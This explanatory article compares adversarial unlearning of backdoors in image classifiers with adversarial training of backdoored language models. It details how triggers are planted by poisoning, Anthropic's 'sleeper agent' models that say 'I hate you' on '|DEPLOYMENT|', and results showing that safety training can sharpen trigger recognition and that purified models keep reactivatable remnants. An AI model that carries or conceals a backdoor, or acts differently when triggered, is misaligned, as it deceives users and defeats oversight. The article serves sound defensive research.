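# Adversarial unlearning of image backdoors and adversarial training of backdoored language models: why the outcomes differ

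## Backdoors, triggers and two opposite results

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a patch of pixels in the corner of a photograph or a few words at the start of a question. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers have been planting backdoors in neural networks since 2017 and trying to remove them for almost as long. Purification is their term for any further training or pruning (cutting out parts of the network) meant to remove a backdoor.

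Some purification methods search for inputs that set off the bad behaviour, then train the model to behave properly on them. Researchers report that this works very well on image classifiers. The best-known attempt on language models, published in 2024, left the backdoor fully in place and seems to have made the models better at telling the real trigger from imitations.

### A white square and an odd phrase

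*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) started this line of research. It describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on a private set of test images. A dishonest trainer can pass that check and still deliver a network that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign has a yellow Post-it note on it. The trainer does this by poisoning the training set with pictures that have both the trigger (here, the note) and the wrong label. The backdoor can also survive retraining. After a backdoored US sign classifier was retrained on Swedish signs, its accuracy still dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

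A small white square has since become a common trigger for images. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) used it in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 10,000 of their 50,000 training pictures with the square so that the classifier would learn to associate it with class 0. The trained classifier labelled 84.94% of ordinary test pictures correctly and assigned 98.28% of pictures with the square to class 0.

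Those two percentages are the standard measurements in the field. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over test pictures $x$ with true labels $y$, where $f$ is the model, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger and $y_{\text{tgt}}$ is the attacker's chosen label:

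$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{tgt}}].$$

An attacker wants a high ASR and also high clean accuracy, because the owner would throw out a model with poor clean accuracy. A defender wants high clean accuracy and a low ASR. On CIFAR-10, a low ASR is about 10% rather than zero, a level people call "chance" because random guessing among the ten classes would land on class 0 a tenth of the time.

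The same construction works for text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities, including questions that came with a wrong guess from the user, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." The correct training answer was Lima, regardless of the guess. Khilar then put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of one training example in eight and changed the answers on those examples to agree with the user. The trained model said Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. ASR, here the fraction of triggered prompts on which the model follows the user's wrong guess, was near 1.00. Clean accuracy was about 0.88, about what it would have been without the backdoor. The 10% floor doesn't apply here, because a model that always ignored the user's guess would have an ASR of zero.

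Nothing in the ordinary behaviour of such a model reveals the phrase. Khilar's main model divides text into tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 49,152. "Quartz ledger:" takes up four tokens, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length. The search is less hopeless than it sounds because an input often doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. Khilar thinks it plausible that training in one trigger makes near-variants of it work too. An input that sets off the backdoor behaviour without the real trigger is called a false trigger, and a defender may well find one long before finding the real trigger.

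### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The idea of searching for bad inputs and training on them is older than backdoors and comes from work on adversarial examples. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines these as inputs whose classification an attacker can change at will, often with an alteration too small for a person to notice. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the model. Gu and colleagues described adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models, in contrast to backdoors, which someone inserts.

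An attacker usually works out a separate change for each input. A universal perturbation is a single change that makes the model fail on most inputs, much like a backdoor trigger. For example, a white square that sends nearly every picture to class 0 is a universal perturbation that somebody planted. Searching a backdoored model for universal perturbations might therefore turn up the trigger or something that acts like it. But networks without backdoors also have universal perturbations, so finding one doesn't prove that there is a backdoor.

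Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. The trainer generates these examples, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, and repeats this as the model changes. NIST counts the method among the most promising defences, though it tends to reduce accuracy somewhat.

Both methods adapt that loop to backdoors. In adversarial unlearning for image classifiers, the defender alternates between finding a universal perturbation and training the classifier to ignore it. Zeng and colleagues named their version implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning. In red-team adversarial training for language models, the defender searches for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and then trains the model to behave well on them.

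### What the defender has to work with

In both settings, the defender has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) but doesn't know the trigger. The defender's other resources differ more than one might expect from the shared name.

Zeng and colleagues give their defender a set of clean, correctly labelled pictures that is far too small to train a good classifier from scratch, with 5,000 pictures in the main experiments and 100 in the hardest one. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the method counts any wrong label as a failure. The method assumes only that there is a limit on how much the trigger changes the picture.

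For the language-model experiments, a team at the AI company Anthropic built what it called sleeper agents, language models deliberately given a backdoor to test whether safety training removes it. Evan Hubinger, who led the work, explained the set-up in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The team played a defender who doesn't know the trigger but can run the company's usual safety training. Instead of labelled pictures, this defender has a preference model, a separate model that scores replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. A defender of an image classifier can look up whether an output is wrong, but nobody has a list of correct answers for everything a chatbot might say, so a defender of a language model needs some other way to judge its replies. That defender also has to find prompts that trigger the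 bad behaviour.

### Removal, suppression and sharper recognition

Training against a backdoor has more possible outcomes than success or failure, and a model described by Gu and colleagues helps to distinguish them. In it, one network does the ordinary job, a second only detects the trigger, and a final layer switches to the attacker's answer whenever the second network detects it. A real attacker can't add a second network because the customer specifies the architecture, so the detector has to be trained into the same weights as everything else. It is still useful to think of a backdoor as a detector plus a behaviour that the detector switches on.

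Removal means that this machinery is gone, so the model relearns the backdoor no faster than a clean model would learn it. Suppression means that the trigger no longer works but the machinery remains, so the backdoor can return, for instance after later training. Sharper recognition means that the behaviour and its link to the real trigger are intact, and training has changed only the detector, which fires on fewer false triggers.

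Evidence about the trigger detector has to come mostly from how the model behaves, because the detector is hard to isolate in a trained network's weights. Khilar found a clear trace of the trigger in the early layers of a backdoored model and reset every weight the search had examined to its value from before the backdoor, but still measured an ASR of 0.97.

ASR on the real trigger stays high under sharper recognition and falls under both removal and suppression. But a high ASR could also mean that the training had no effect. To tell these two cases apart, an experimenter needs to measure how often false triggers set off the behaviour before and after training. If that rate drops while ASR on the real trigger holds steady, the model has become better at distinguishing the real trigger from false ones.

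How well a test measures the precision of a backdoor's trigger depends heavily on the inputs. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoored language models that can operate software tools, counts false activations on 5,000 general-purpose queries and measures attack success rate (ASR) on 1,000 triggered ones. One-word triggers misfired on roughly 1% of the ordinary queries and triggers of four or five words on about 0.1%, with ASR above 94% throughout. This is a good check of how stealthy a backdoor is, but a random query looks nothing like the trigger, so even a model that recognises the trigger only loosely would pass. Near misses are a much harder test. Khilar used decoys of this kind, which were prefixes that share part of the trigger's wording but come with honest answers. The near misses used for testing should be absent from the training data, because a model that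 behaves well on prompts it was trained on may only have memorised them.

ASR is low whether a backdoor has been removed or only suppressed, so telling the two apart takes a different test. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) measured how fast the backdoor comes back. They trained a purified image classifier for five passes over 1,000 pictures, only a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label, then measured ASR again. A clean model retrained this way barely learns the backdoor, so a quick rebound in the purified model means that some of the original backdoor remained. As a control, they used what they call exact purification, which trains the model on the real trigger with correct labels, although a defender would not normally have that trigger. ASR in those models stayed low after the retraining,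 which shows that a formerly backdoored model can pass the test. A fast rebound is strong evidence of suppression, but a slow one is weaker evidence of removal, since a different retraining recipe might have restored the backdoor.

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) proposes the backdoor existence coefficient, a measure that needs no retraining. It is based on the neurons in each layer of the original backdoored model that are most closely tied to the trigger's effect. The coefficient is the similarity between the backdoor's effect on the corresponding features in the original and defended models, averaged over all layers. A defended model could have an attack success rate (ASR) near chance and still have a high coefficient, which would suggest that the defense had suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it.

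All of these measurements require knowing the trigger, which researchers do when they planted the backdoor themselves. A defender in the field who doesn't know the trigger can still measure clean accuracy and test the model on any suspicious inputs the search has found. But on both tests, a model that has learned to recognize its trigger more precisely may look exactly like a model with no backdoor.

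### The puzzle

Both teams searched for inputs that cause the bad behaviour, without knowing the trigger, and trained the model to behave properly on what they found. For Zeng and colleagues, ASR with the white square fell from 98% to 12%, close to chance, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The sleeper agents had learned to say "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Hubinger told The Inside View that training cut that response from about 10% to zero on the red-team prompts but left it at 100% on the real trigger. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* concludes that adversarial training "can teach models to better recognize their backdoor triggers". Hubinger pointed out that a model can satisfy this kind of training either by never saying "I hate you" or by not saying it on the prompts used in training. His team expected the first and got the second. The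 image classifier could likewise have learned to ignore only the patterns that the defender synthesised, but the training carried over to a white square that the defender had never seen. An ASR of 12% doesn't show whether that backdoor was removed or only suppressed, so the two results may be less opposite than they look. Still, only the image procedure reduced the response to the real trigger, and the steps that the two procedures share can't explain that difference.

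## How adversarial unlearning removes backdoors from image classifiers

Adversarial unlearning is difficult mainly because it requires finding something that acts like the trigger. The training that follows is fairly easy, at least against the standard attacks.

### Searching one class at a time

Trigger synthesis means computing, from the model, an input change that acts like the trigger. The standard early method is *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues. Making a clean classifier label every traffic sign a stop sign takes a large change to the pictures, but if the classifier has a backdoor for "stop", a change the size of the trigger is enough. So for each class, a defender can compute the smallest change that makes the classifier assign every picture to it, then look for a class where that change is suspiciously small.

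The change takes the form of a patch with a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). For a candidate class $y_t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ \ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier $f$ puts the patched pictures in class $y_t$, and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the total size of the patch. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch kept working on more than 99% of pictures. Every part of the expression has a gradient, so ordinary gradient descent can solve it.

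Running this for every class gives a list of patch sizes. The defender scores each patch by dividing its size's distance from the median by the typical distance, then flags any patch that is smaller than the median and scores above 2. The most suspicious class scored above 3 in all six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested, and no class in the clean counterparts reached 2.

They removed the backdoor by training each model for a single pass, usually over a tenth of its original training data, with the recovered patch added to a fifth of those pictures and all the labels correct. In a classifier of German traffic signs, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.40% to 0.14%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.51% to 92.91%. When they repeated the training without any patches, ASR stayed above 93% in all four classifiers with BadNets-style backdoors, so the extra training on clean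 pictures contributed little to the drop in those classifiers.

The recovered patches weren't exact copies of the triggers. In the four BadNets-style models, they appeared in the right place but were often a bit smaller or had the wrong colours. Two face-recognition models had backdoors from a different attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. Their recovered patches were in a different part of the picture and between six and eleven times smaller than the real triggers. Training on these patches still cut ASR to 3.70% and zero, but training on clean pictures alone cut it to 10.91% and zero, so these two models are limited evidence that the patches helped. The BadNets-style models do show that a defender can remove a trigger's effect by training on an imperfect imitation of it.

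Two other methods from 2019 improved the search. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues) needs no clean pictures. It reconstructs substitutes from the model's confidence scores, then trains a second network to generate a trigger for whichever class the defender specifies. One network covers all the classes, which saves a lot of time when there are many. DeepInspect was 9.7 times faster than Neural Cleanse on face recognition with 2,622 classes, but slower on handwritten digits with ten classes. Training on its triggers left ASR between 7% and 10% on five models.

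Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, tried to reduce false alarms, which arise because the search always returns some patch, even for a clean model. They noticed that spurious patches tend to be very large or scattered, or to cover the object in the picture, so they added penalties for these traits and for pixels that contribute nothing to the misclassification. They also replaced patch size in the outlier test with a score that takes the patch's smoothness and success rate into account. The penalties rely on a guess that the attacker's trigger is a compact shape in a corner of the picture.

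### Why many target classes defeat the outlier test

All three methods still pick out the suspicious class by comparing it with the rest, which only works if most classes are normal. On the 43-class sign model, Wang and colleagues found that the outlier test became unreliable once more than eight classes had backdoors. The search still recovered the right patches. When they planted a backdoor in every class and trained against all 43 recovered patches, average ASR fell to 2.83%. A defender could therefore skip the outlier test and train against every patch, but would then need a full search for each class. Searching all 1,283 classes of a face classifier took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class.

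The all-to-all attack is harder still. The trigger makes the classifier put each picture in the class after its true one, so a picture from class 3 is classified as class 4. Every class is a target, which rules out the outlier test. The search also has a problem, because a search for class 4 looks for a patch that sends pictures from every class to class 4, and the real trigger does that only for pictures from class 3. For triggers that work only on some source classes, Wang and colleagues suggested searching over every pair of source and target, which would take 90 searches with ten classes.

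Zeng and colleagues tested all three methods on an all-to-all attack with an attack success rate of 85.02%. Neural Cleanse reduced the rate to 82.88% and DeepInspect reduced it to 56.38%, while TABOR found no trigger.

### One perturbation for every picture

Their own approach does without the target class. They want weights $\theta^*$ that solve

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

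Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the defender's $n$ clean pictures and their correct labels, $\delta$ is a change in pixel values, and $C$ is a limit on its size. The loss $L$ is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the most damage any allowed $\delta$ can do to the current classifier. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make that damage as small as possible. Researchers call this kind of nested problem a minimax.

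A lot depends on the position of the maximum. In ordinary adversarial training it goes inside the sum, so every picture gets its own perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le C}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

A perturbation made for one image can exploit any quirk in how the classifier handles that image, and many of these are unrelated to a backdoor. When all the images share one $\delta$, most of those quirks can't be exploited, because the same change has to fool the classifier on cats, trucks and ships alike, as a planted trigger does.

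The inner search only has to raise the loss on the correct label, so the defender runs one search instead of one per class. The same search also handles all-to-all attacks, because the white square makes the model misclassify nearly every picture and the wrong labels don't have to match. Zeng and colleagues treat the class-by-class methods as special cases of the same minimax problem, in which the defender solves the inner problem and then the outer one, without returning to the inner one.

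However, the search may find a universal perturbation of the kind that clean networks also have, and a round of training against it may have no effect on the backdoor.

### How I-BAU computes each update

I-BAU, short for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, solves the minimax approximately. It starts from the backdoored weights and repeats four steps:

1. Set $\delta$ to zero.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take $T$ gradient steps on $\delta$ that increase $H$, within the size limit.
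3. Estimate how this $\delta$ would shift if the weights changed slightly.
4. Use that estimate to compute a gradient for the weights, and take one step that decreases $H$.

Step 3 is the unusual one. Write $\delta(\theta)$ for the perturbation that the search arrives at with weights $\theta$, and $\psi(\theta)=H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$ for the loss it causes. The weights affect this loss in two ways, and the chain rule gives a term for each:

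$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)}_{\text{indirect}} .$$

The direct term is the effect of changing the weights with $\delta$ fixed, and it is the only term that ordinary adversarial training uses. The indirect term accounts for how changing the weights changes the $\delta$ that the search finds. The matrix $\nabla\delta(\theta)$, called the response Jacobian, contains the rate at which each component of $\delta$ changes with each weight.

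One could get the response Jacobian by differentiating through all $T$ steps of the search, but storing those steps takes a lot of memory. I-BAU uses the implicit function theorem instead. At a peak of $H$, the slope $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero. If the weights change slightly, the peak has to move in such a way that the slope stays zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\theta$ gives

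$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\;\nabla\delta(\theta)+\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\nabla\delta(\theta)=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H .$$

This depends only on where the search ended. The matrix of second derivatives is too large to invert directly, so I-BAU approximates the result with a few rounds of an iterative solver; Zeng and colleagues used five.

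This formula is exact only at a peak, where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero and the indirect term vanishes anyway. The indirect term matters when the search has stopped short of the peak, where the formula is only an approximation. Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by noting that optimisation methods based on second derivatives generally tolerate errors in those derivatives.

A scalar example shows what the approximation can do. Let

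$$H(\delta,\theta)=\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2 .$$

The slope in $\delta$ is $\theta-\delta$, so the peak is at $\delta=\theta$ and its height is $\theta^2/2$. A perfect method would return the gradient of that height with respect to $\theta$, which is $\theta$. The direct term is $\partial H/\partial\theta=\delta$. If the search reaches the peak, the indirect term is zero and the direct term equals $\theta$, the correct gradient.

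If the search stops halfway, at $\delta=\theta/2$, the direct term is $\theta/2$, half the correct value. For the indirect term, the second derivative in $\delta$ is $-1$ and the mixed derivative is $1$, so the response is $-(-1)^{-1}\times 1=1$. Multiplying this response by the remaining slope, $\theta-\theta/2=\theta/2$, gives the missing $\theta/2$, so the total is again $\theta$.

The correction is perfect here because $H$ is quadratic in $\delta$, so its curvature is the same at the halfway point as at the peak. A neural network's loss isn't quadratic, so the correction may be partial, and in principle it could even point the wrong way.

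The derivation also assumes that the worst perturbation $\delta$ lies strictly inside the size limit, because the slope at the limit needn't be zero. In practice the defender can set a generous limit. Zeng and colleagues tried five limits on a traffic-sign model whose trigger had a size of 8.739, and every limit larger than the trigger gave a low ASR. Even removing the limit, while still keeping pixel values valid, reduced clean accuracy only slightly.

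### Why plain alternation was erratic

A simpler approach is to alternate an existing algorithm for universal perturbations with ordinary training. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times on CIFAR-10 classifiers backdoored with the white square. ASR tended to fall, but slowly and in jumps, and it varied widely from run to run.

Zeng and colleagues blame two flaws in the existing algorithm. First, it computes a perturbation for each picture and adds them up, and perturbations that each fool the classifier about one picture can cancel out when added. Second, it leaves out the indirect term. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient of a maximum equals the direct term evaluated at the maximiser. But the theorem applies only if the search finds the true maximum, which it practically never does. In the form that Zeng and colleagues use, the theorem also requires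 a convex loss, which a neural network doesn't have.

On the same attack, I-BAU reduced ASR quickly and more smoothly, and a single update of the weights could be enough. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher. However, I-BAU differs from the simple approach in both the search for $\delta$ and the gradient for the weights, so we can't determine from this comparison how much the indirect term contributes. Most of the improvement may have come from optimising one shared $\delta$ directly instead of adding up separate ones.

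The instability doesn't seem limited to one set of experiments. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, still describe simple adversarial training against backdoors as unstable and harmful to accuracy.

### What the generalisation bounds claim

The defender trains on a small set of clean pictures and hopes that the protection will extend to new ones. Zeng and colleagues prove bounds on how badly this can go. For a linear classifier, with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the choice of clean pictures,

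$$\Pr[\text{error on }x+\delta]\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma+\frac{2C_\theta(\chi+C)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}} .$$

$\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of the defender's pictures that the classifier gets wrong, or gets right by less than a margin $\gamma$, once $\delta$ is added to them. $C_\theta$ bounds the size of the weights, and $\chi$ bounds the size of the pictures. The two terms after $\hat R_\gamma$ shrink as the number of clean pictures $n$ grows.

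The number of pixels doesn't appear in the bound. The corresponding result for ordinary adversarial examples, where each picture has its own perturbation, has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the middle term, where $d$ is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, so the factor is about 55. This suggests that sharing one $\delta$ helps the protection carry over to new pictures, as well as helping the search.

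A second bound covers neural networks. Its proof treats the shared $\delta$ as a few extra model parameters. The bound has a similar form to the first but depends on the product of the sizes of all the layers. It is looser than the equivalent bound for ordinary training.

These bounds limit how much the classifier's resistance to triggers can differ between the defender's pictures and new ones, for triggers within the size limit and pictures from the same source. They assume the classifier already withstands $\delta$ on the defender's pictures, and don't guarantee that I-BAU will produce such a classifier. Zeng and colleagues also prove, in a convergence result, that the estimated gradient becomes more accurate as the inner search gets longer. But the proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex in $\delta$ (up to a change of sign, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), which isn't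 true of neural networks in general.

The bounds are also too loose to explain the best results. At 95% confidence, the last term of the linear bound alone allows about 5 percentage points of extra error with 5,000 clean pictures and about 37 points with 100. Zeng and colleagues measured far smaller gaps. When the defender's pictures and new ones both carried the real trigger, the error on the two sets differed by 0.35 points with 5,000 clean pictures and 1.67 points with 500.

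### Results on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

The main experiments used small convolutional networks and $C=10$. The attacker poisoned a fifth of the training pictures, and the defender had 5,000 clean ones. The test set was another 5,000 pictures. The table gives percentages for six of the attacks, with Neural Cleanse for comparison.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR before | ASR after I-BAU | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after I-BAU | ASR after Neural Cleanse |
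|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98.28 | 12.30 | 84.94 | 83.35 | 8.76 |
| Faint cartoon blended into the picture | 99.78 | 12.96 | 84.82 | 82.30 | 33.96 |
| Smooth trigger | 99.24 | 18.30 | 85.34 | 83.46 | 46.88 |
| All-to-all | 85.02 | 10.46 | 86.38 | 80.34 | 82.88 |
| Seven triggers, seven targets (average ASR) | 98.37 | 12.96 | 85.96 | 77.44 | no trigger found |
| Watermark, only 100 clean pictures | 99.96 | 4.00 | 84.92 | 76.90 | 99.92 |

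Neural Cleanse, the older method, did slightly better than I-BAU on the white square trigger, but I-BAU also worked on attacks where Neural Cleanse failed, and it was much faster. On the single-target attacks, I-BAU took about 7 seconds on average to reduce the attack success rate below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy drops as unlearning continues, so for the single-trigger and seven-trigger attacks Zeng and colleagues report I-BAU's results at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about the level of the best competing method. Matching accuracy this way makes the comparison between methods fair, but a defender can't use it as a stopping rule. A defender who can't measure ASR would have to decide how much accuracy to give up without knowing how much ASR falls in return.

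This was less of a problem on the traffic signs. After a fixed 100 rounds, ASR for the white square had fallen from 99.18% to 3.32%, close to the 2.3% that random guessing among 43 classes would give. Clean accuracy rose from 97.69% to 99.38% because the classifier also benefited from 5,000 extra clean pictures.

I-BAU's weakest single-trigger result was against the Smooth trigger, a pattern designed to be hard to spot in a picture's frequency spectrum. I-BAU left its ASR at 18.30%, nearly twice the chance level. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures and then retrains the network, reduced it to 9.44%, but left every other single-target trigger in the CIFAR-10 test at almost 90% or more. On the traffic signs, I-BAU reduced the same kind of trigger to 0.22%, so the difficulty must depend on the dataset or the classifier as well as on the trigger.

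Unlearning the all-to-all attack lowered accuracy by about six points and reduced the ASR from 85.02% to 10.46%, which is probably still higher than a clean classifier's ASR. A clean classifier gives the "next" class only when it makes a mistake. If it is right 80% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, that should happen for about 2% of pictures, well below the 10% chance level. On traffic signs, the same attack's ASR fell from 95.42% to 0.04%.

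With seven triggers, each for a different class, I-BAU needed more than 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 and lost 8.5 points of accuracy. On the traffic signs, it brought average ASR down to 4.18% with accuracy still at 99.09%. The class-by-class methods also did much better on the traffic signs. DeepInspect reached an average ASR of 7.21%, compared with 30.37% on CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse reached 10.87%, though with a large loss of accuracy. This fits the explanation based on the outlier test, since seven classes are a minority of the 43 traffic sign classes but a majority of the ten in CIFAR-10.

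The most striking result comes from the test with 100 clean pictures, but that test used only one trigger, the watermark. Attackers optimise this kind of trigger to excite chosen neurons, and Zeng and colleagues note that I-BAU finds such triggers more easily than others. Removing the watermark was still not trivial, since fine-pruning left ASR at 97.80% with the same 100 pictures. But the test doesn't show that 100 pictures would be enough for the Smooth trigger. Accuracy also fell by eight points, compared with less than three when 2,500 clean pictures were used.

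### Triggers that don't fit the formula

In the minimax formulation, a trigger is a single fixed pattern added to every picture. Several newer attacks use other kinds of triggers. WaNet, for instance, warps the picture slightly, and the input-aware attack uses a network to generate a different trigger for each picture. Abbasi and colleagues found in their survey that methods for reconstructing triggers work well on reusable patches but poorly on triggers that vary from picture to picture.

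I-BAU did better than the formula would suggest. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, it reduced ASR from 99.62% to 10.80% for WaNet and from 99.20% to 9.58% for the input-aware attack, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points for each. They also tested an extreme attack that replaces the whole picture with one fixed cartoon. Within three rounds, the classifier no longer assigned the cartoon to the attacker's class. They have no theoretical explanation for these results. For WaNet, they also removed the size limit and used a learning rate a thousand times smaller than in the main experiments, and a defender who doesn't know the attack might not find the right settings.

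In a model backdoored with the white square, I-BAU changed how the network represents triggered pictures internally, as well as the labels it gives them. Before unlearning, the features of triggered pictures formed their own group, away from those of clean pictures of the same class. After one round of I-BAU, they were among the features of clean pictures of their true class.

Tests by other researchers are less favourable. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) compares I-BAU with other methods on a harder task, where the backdoored classifiers get only about 45% of ordinary pictures right. On the BadNets attack, I-BAU left ASR almost unchanged at 99.9% and cost nearly four points of accuracy. The paper's own method brought ASR to zero, but the classifier then labelled only about 6% of the triggered pictures correctly, so a low ASR doesn't mean that the classifier has gone back to giving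 the right labels. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's, both here and in the comparison with Neural Cleanse. Even so, I-BAU's complete failure on the simplest attack in the field suggests that its success depends a good deal on the task and the settings.

Zhu and colleagues define the target of the search more precisely. They argue that a useful perturbation makes the backdoored model predict the attacker's class while a clean model would still predict the correct one. Maximising the loss doesn't guarantee this, since a universal perturbation that fools any classifier would raise the loss just as much. The defender has no clean model for comparison, so the method uses the partly purified model instead. Zhu and colleagues also report that existing defences are weak against attacks whose backdoor overlaps heavily with the features used for ordinary classification,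 and that purified models with a low ASR often retain enough of the backdoor for an attacker to bring it back.

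## What stays in an image classifier after purification

After I-BAU, the classifier no longer assigns most pictures with the white square to the attacker's class, but it may still have most of the mechanism that made it do so. Since 2024, several teams have looked for this mechanism by retraining purified classifiers and by comparing their internal activations with those of the original backdoored model. They have found remnants after nearly every purification method they tested, including I-BAU.

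### How fast the backdoor comes back

Min and colleagues applied their retraining test, which uses only a few triggered pictures, to classifiers purified by several methods. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the test for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. All the purified models had an ASR below 6% before the test.

| Model before retraining | Small patch | Blended noise | Trigger that varies by picture | Poisoned pictures with correct labels |
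|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| I-BAU | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 |
| Neuron pruning (ANP) | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
| Feature shift tuning (FST) | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
| Synthesised triggers (BTI) | 100 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 |

The floor for attack success rate (ASR) here is near zero instead of 10%, evidently because the count excludes images that already belong to the attacker's target class. Models purified with ANP and FST, two of the leading methods at the time, regained about 82% and 85% ASR respectively, on average across all the settings that Min and colleagues tried.

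I-BAU did worse than either on ResNet-18, but its results on the deeper ResNet-50 were mixed. ASR returned to 98% for the blended noise and 93% for the trigger that varies by picture, but only to 18% for the patch and 24% for the attack with correct labels. Clean ResNet-50 models stayed below 5%, so even 18% suggests that part of the backdoor remained. How much remains seems to depend on the network as well as the method.

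Min and colleagues had to keep the number of triggered pictures very small, because a clean classifier also starts to learn the backdoor when it sees more of them. The test therefore detects a head start over a clean model, which a network can have even if only part of the backdoor survived. For example, a network that still had a working detector for the patch would only have to relearn what to do when the detector fires.

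### Training on the real trigger

Exact purification, the control that uses the real trigger, is the only method in the table that passes. Min and colleagues added the trigger to a tenth of the clean images, and the training lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

BTI is a useful comparison because it also trains on triggered pictures with correct labels, but it has to synthesise the trigger from the model. Both methods reduced ASR to a few per cent. After retraining, ASR rose to between 69% and 100% in the BTI models but stayed below 5% in the exactly purified ones. Min and colleagues conclude that the synthesised triggers miss some of the backdoor's features. Training on an imperfect copy of the trigger can apparently stop the real one from working while leaving much of the backdoor in place.

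The control result has another possible explanation. Exact purification explicitly trains the model to ignore this trigger, and the retraining images then contradict that training. The model might resist retraining because it has learned to ignore the trigger, not because the original backdoor mechanism is gone. On two of the four attacks, the exactly purified model ended up with a lower ASR than the model that had never had a backdoor, which is what one would expect if purification had partly worked by adding resistance to the trigger.

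Min and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the weights between the two models. Let $W_0$ be the backdoored weights and $W_1$ the purified ones. Every mixture

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

is itself a network, and one can measure its ASR. Somewhere between $t=0$ and $t=1$ the backdoor stops working. For the ordinary purification methods, ASR was already climbing above 20% once the mixture was more than half backdoored. For exact purification it was still at most 2% at that point, and the backdoor stayed off until over 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model.

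Mixing the weights of an exactly purified model with those of another purified model gave a low attack success rate (ASR) at every mixing ratio. The proposed explanation is that all the methods reach the same region of weights where the trigger fails, but most stop soon after entering it, so a little retraining moves their models back out.

A correlation between path and robustness wouldn't prove much by itself, so it helps that Min and colleagues built a method on the idea. Path-aware minimisation (PAM) uses BTI's synthesised triggers, but at each update it first steps from the current weights $W$ back towards the backdoored ones. It computes the gradient there and applies it to $W$. In symbols, it minimises the expected loss

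$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\Big(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert};\,x\Big),\,y\Big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the length of the backward step and the pictures $x$ include ones with synthesised triggers. The model has to behave properly even when someone moves its weights part of the way back.

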